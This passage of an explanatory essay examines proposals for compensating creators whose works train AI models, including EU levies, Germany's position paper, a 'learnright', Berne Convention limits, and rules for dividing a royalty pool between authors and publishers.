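Creators could still keep their works out of training by putting them behind a paywall or login, and they could license retrieval separately. But a photographer who wants everyone to see her pictures for free would have to accept training on them too. If she withdrew them instead, as some people did on Unsplash and DeviantArt, the public would lose access to pictures that cost nothing to show.

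A company couldn't avoid the payment by training its model abroad. This may help explain why the French developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, since its American competitors would have to pay too. Although Open Future consulted Mistral, it says its proposal is entirely its own.

Revenue from model access is hard to define because a search company, for example, may put a model in a free product and sell no access to it. Open Future would treat some uses as "deemed model access" but hasn't settled the unit for counting them. It also hasn't settled the rate or the line between free and commercial use of open models.

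Germany's position paper of November 27, 2026, proposes payments when AI-generated text, music or video competes directly with human work (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). Rightsholders who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collective organisations, and those who opt out could negotiate their own licences. This plan would tie payment to harm more closely than a charge on all AI revenue would. But someone would have to decide whether a picture of a lighthouse replaced a photographer's sale or illustrated a blog post that would otherwise have had no picture. The position paper doesn't specify who would decide this or how to calculate the fee.

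The European Parliament prefers voluntary collective licences for each sector, with help from the EU's intellectual property office. For the press, it suggests presuming that a collective organisation represents every publisher whose articles AI systems use, unless the publisher chooses to license individually. In practice, that would resemble an extended licence. It also asks the European Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets whose readers and revenue they demonstrably divert.

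Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, instead propose strengthening individual rights first, by creating a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training. They expect markets to set a reasonable price. The new right would settle whether developers legally need permission, but it wouldn't reduce the number of negotiations, so millions of small owners would probably still need collective organisations to exercise it for them.

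| Proposal | What triggers payment | What developers would pay | Can a rightsholder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's working paper | Commercial use of an AI product | A revenue-linked royalty, at a rate still to be set | No |
| Open Future | Commercial supply of model access in the EU | A percentage of EU revenue, still to be set | Only by restricting access to the work |
| German government | AI output that competes directly with human work | Not yet specified | Yes |
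| European Parliament | A licence for training | A negotiated price | Yes |
| Learnright | A licence for training | A negotiated price | Yes |

None of these proposals is law. Germany has led other EU governments in requesting new copyright rules, but reports differ on how many countries are involved. *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (Euronews, 2026) reported 11 in all on November 17, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reported 15 three days later, and *UE / Droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026) reported 13 on December 3. Hesse points out that the request creates no duties for AI companies until the Commission proposes a law and the EU adopts it. Mills expects a draft in the first half of 2027.

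### Would international law allow it?

A compulsory scheme also has to satisfy the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Its three-step test allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in special cases, and only if they don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

The first condition is hard to meet because AI training can involve almost any published work. But exceptions for private copying also affect a huge number of works and have survived, so meeting the condition may depend on how precisely the law defines the permitted use.

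Wolters Kluwer's article reports an argument that training passes the second condition because one work among so many earns too little from training to matter. Sag's strongest point against voluntary licensing is the same, so it helps the case for a compulsory licence. The argument is weaker for AI output that competes with the original work. If a licence covered only the copies made for training, a developer whose model reproduced song lyrics could still be liable, as OpenAI was in Munich.

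Payment helps with the third condition, though it may not be enough if authors have no way to refuse. The article concludes that a licence narrow enough to satisfy the treaty would leave developers with too much legal risk, while one broad enough to protect them might violate it. That seems too pessimistic about a licence limited to training, because developers would still gain a lot from knowing that training was lawful, even if they had to prevent or license copying in their products' answers.

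### What would a 1 percent levy raise?

Reports by Fortune and The Next Web put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. A 1 percent levy on that revenue would raise $1.08 billion a year. Divided equally, it would pay $108 for each of ten million works, or about $1 for each of a billion web pages.

The levy would have to be about 6.6 percent to pay $714 for each of the ten million works, the first-year royalty equivalent to a $3,000 fee in the earlier example. With 100 million works, it would have to be 66 percent. The payment per work therefore depends as much on how many works qualify as on the rate.

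A regional scheme would have less to share. Suppose a quarter of the revenue comes from the EU, administration takes a tenth of the money, and libraries and similar institutions get a fifth of the rest.

| Stage | Total left | Amount per work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of worldwide revenue | $1.08 billion | $108.00 |
| EU revenue only | $270 million | $27.00 |
| After administration | $243 million | $24.30 |
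| After the institutions' share | $194.4 million | $19.44 |
| Author's half, if the publisher gets the other half | $97.2 million | $9.72 |

Few authors would write another book for $9.72 a year. The money might matter more to an illustrator with 2,000 eligible pictures, who would receive $19,440 a year if each picture counted as a work. But a fund that paid $9.72 a year for each picture would soon attract many more pictures.

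If each payment costs a few dollars to send, an organisation will set a minimum payout. With a $20 minimum and about $1.08 per web page, anyone with fewer than 19 pages would get nothing that year. The organisation could carry those balances forward, but if it gave unclaimed money to everyone else, small creators would in effect subsidise large ones.

Orphan works have the same effect. If 13 percent of the ten million works had no traceable owner, their share of the $1.08 billion would be about $140 million. An organisation allowed to give this money to its members has little reason to search hard for the owners. A thorough search can succeed, as in the Anthropic settlement, where rightsholders claimed more than 91 percent of the books. But those books had registered copyrights, and rightsholders could claim about $3,000 per book, a much stronger reason to come forward than $108.

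### Rules for dividing a pool

Suppose a fund has $10,000 to divide among a poet, a novelist and a reporter. The poet has 20 poems totaling 4,000 words, the novelist has one book of 96,000 words, and the reporter has 179 articles totaling 100,000 words. In one year, AI systems retrieved the poems 100 times, passages from the novel 300 times and the articles 3,600 times.

The fund could also pay according to need. Say it measures need by how far each person's income falls below $30,000. The poet earns $10,000, the novelist $25,000 and the reporter $50,000.

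| Rule | Poet | Novelist | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | $3,333 | $3,333 | $3,333 |
| Equal share per work | $1,000 | $50 | $8,950 |
| Length | $200 | $4,800 | $5,000 |
| Measured retrieval | $250 | $750 | $9,000 |
| Need | $8,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

Equal shares per person are easy to calculate, but the fund has to decide who counts as a creator. Including everyone who has ever posted a comment would make each payment very small, while including only published authors would leave many people whose writing trained the model with nothing.

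An equal share per work would encourage authors to split their writing into smaller pieces, just as payment by length would encourage padding. An equal share would also lead people to register thousands of AI-generated poems, which cost almost nothing to produce. A fund could require proof that a person wrote each work, but checking that proof would cost more than the $108 payment.

Records of how often chatbots retrieve a work give the best evidence that somebody wanted that particular work. But dividing training money by retrieval favours news and reference material, because people rarely ask a chatbot to fetch a novel, even if it learned to write dialogue from thousands of them. A fund could first divide the training money between broad categories, perhaps using each category's share of developers' training data, and use retrieval only to divide the money within the news category.

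A cap can make the payments less unequal. If nobody in the example could receive more than $5,000 for retrieval, the reporter would give up $4,000. Dividing that between the poet and the novelist in proportion to how much their work was used would raise the poet's payment to $1,250 and the novelist's to $3,750. Britain similarly caps each author's public lending payments. A cap makes sense if the first few thousand dollars do most to keep someone writing, but it is harder to defend if the best-paid reporter spends the money on research.

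Of the possible bases for dividing the money, need is the least connected to the use of a work, and it would require private information about people's incomes. Still, many collective organisations already deduct money for cultural and social purposes as well as for administration. Grants can support a new book before it has any readers, which payments for past use cannot do. But a committee has to choose the recipients, which is also a weakness of prizes.

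Before applying any of these rules, a scheme has to decide which contributors can take part. India's plan pays registered rightsholders, and Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that this leaves out Wikipedia and similar projects, whose volunteers let everyone reuse their work for free. Even if the volunteers don't want royalties, these projects still have to pay for servers. Open Future would include them, along with public broadcasters, in the share it reserves for libraries and archives.

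### Lessons from music streaming

Streaming services have long argued over two ways to divide subscription income. Under the pro-rata rule, which most services use, all the money goes into one pool and each recording is paid in proportion to its share of all plays. Under the user-centric rule, the service divides each subscriber's payment among only the recordings that subscriber played. SoundCloud began paying some independent musicians this way in 2021.

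The same choice arises when an AI company shares subscription income with publishers. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $4 a month. One is a trader whose software retrieves 390 financial articles, and the other is a cook who retrieves 10 recipes.

| Rule | Financial publishers | Recipe publishers | Payment per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $7.80 | $0.20 | 2 cents |
| User-centric | $4.00 | $4.00 | 40 cents |

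Under the pro-rata rule, most of the cook's money goes to publishers whose articles the cook never used. The user-centric rule divides each subscriber's money among the sources that person chose. This suits small publishers with loyal readers, especially if a few customers run software agents that fetch pages all day. But it also pays 39 times as much for a recipe as for a financial article because the cook asks fewer questions, and the recipe isn't necessarily worth that much more.

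The rules also differ in how easy they are to cheat. Imagine 1,000 subscribers who each pay $5 a month, of which $4 goes to publishers. Ordinary subscribers retrieve 400 pages each. One subscriber owns a website and writes a program that makes the chatbot fetch the site's pages 20,000 times. Under the pro-rata rule, the website receives nearly 5 percent of the $4,000 pool, or about $191, in return for a $5 subscription. Under the user-centric rule, it receives at most the $4 that its owner contributed.

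User-centric payment also has drawbacks. The AI company has to record which sources each person used, and those records can reveal an illness or a legal problem. People who use a chatbot for free contribute no subscription money to divide, so the sources they use earn nothing from them unless the company assigns free users a share of its advertising revenue. A business that pays $1 million a year for access would direct far more money to the sources it uses than a student would.

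Neither rule helps to divide money for training, because an answer from the model's parameters leaves no record of the books behind it.

### Do authors get the money, or do publishers?

A fund can divide its money sensibly between works and still pay very little to the people who made them. Authors and musicians often transfer their rights to a publisher or record label, which then receives the payment. On October 16, 2026, Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on whether human rights law supports payment for AI training. She warns that payments in the name of creators' rights may leave creators "with little or nothing", according to *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026).

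Izyumenko's argument rests on the difference between an author and a copyright owner. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects people's interests in works they authored. A record label that bought a song isn't its author, so a law that increases the label's income doesn't necessarily advance the human right that politicians cite to justify the law.

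There is still an economic case for paying publishers, because they bear part of the first-copy cost. They edit and market books, and they lose money on the ones that fail. A newspaper pays its reporters before anyone reads their articles. Because this case rests on investment, lawmakers who rely on it should ask how much of the payment goes into new work.

One remedy is to give authors a separate claim to payment. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with a statutory payment, made directly to authors, for commercial AI training, according to Infojustice. Existing European schemes of this type sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers. Open Future similarly wants a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and a claim that nobody can waive.

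The ban on waivers protects authors because publishers usually write the contracts. Without it, a publisher could put a waiver in its standard agreement, and a first-time novelist would probably sign it. Mandatory collective management adds further protection because the organisation pays the author directly rather than through the publisher.

Even so, a publisher can respond by changing other terms. Suppose it would have offered $10,000 for a new novel, and both sides expect the fund to pay the author $300 over the life of the book. If few other publishers want the novel, the publisher could offer $9,700. The author would still expect $10,000 in total, and the publisher would save $300. If several publishers were competing for the book, the author would keep more of the $300.

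The publisher can't make this adjustment to a contract it has already signed, so authors of existing books are the most certain to benefit from a direct claim. But paying them does little to encourage new books.
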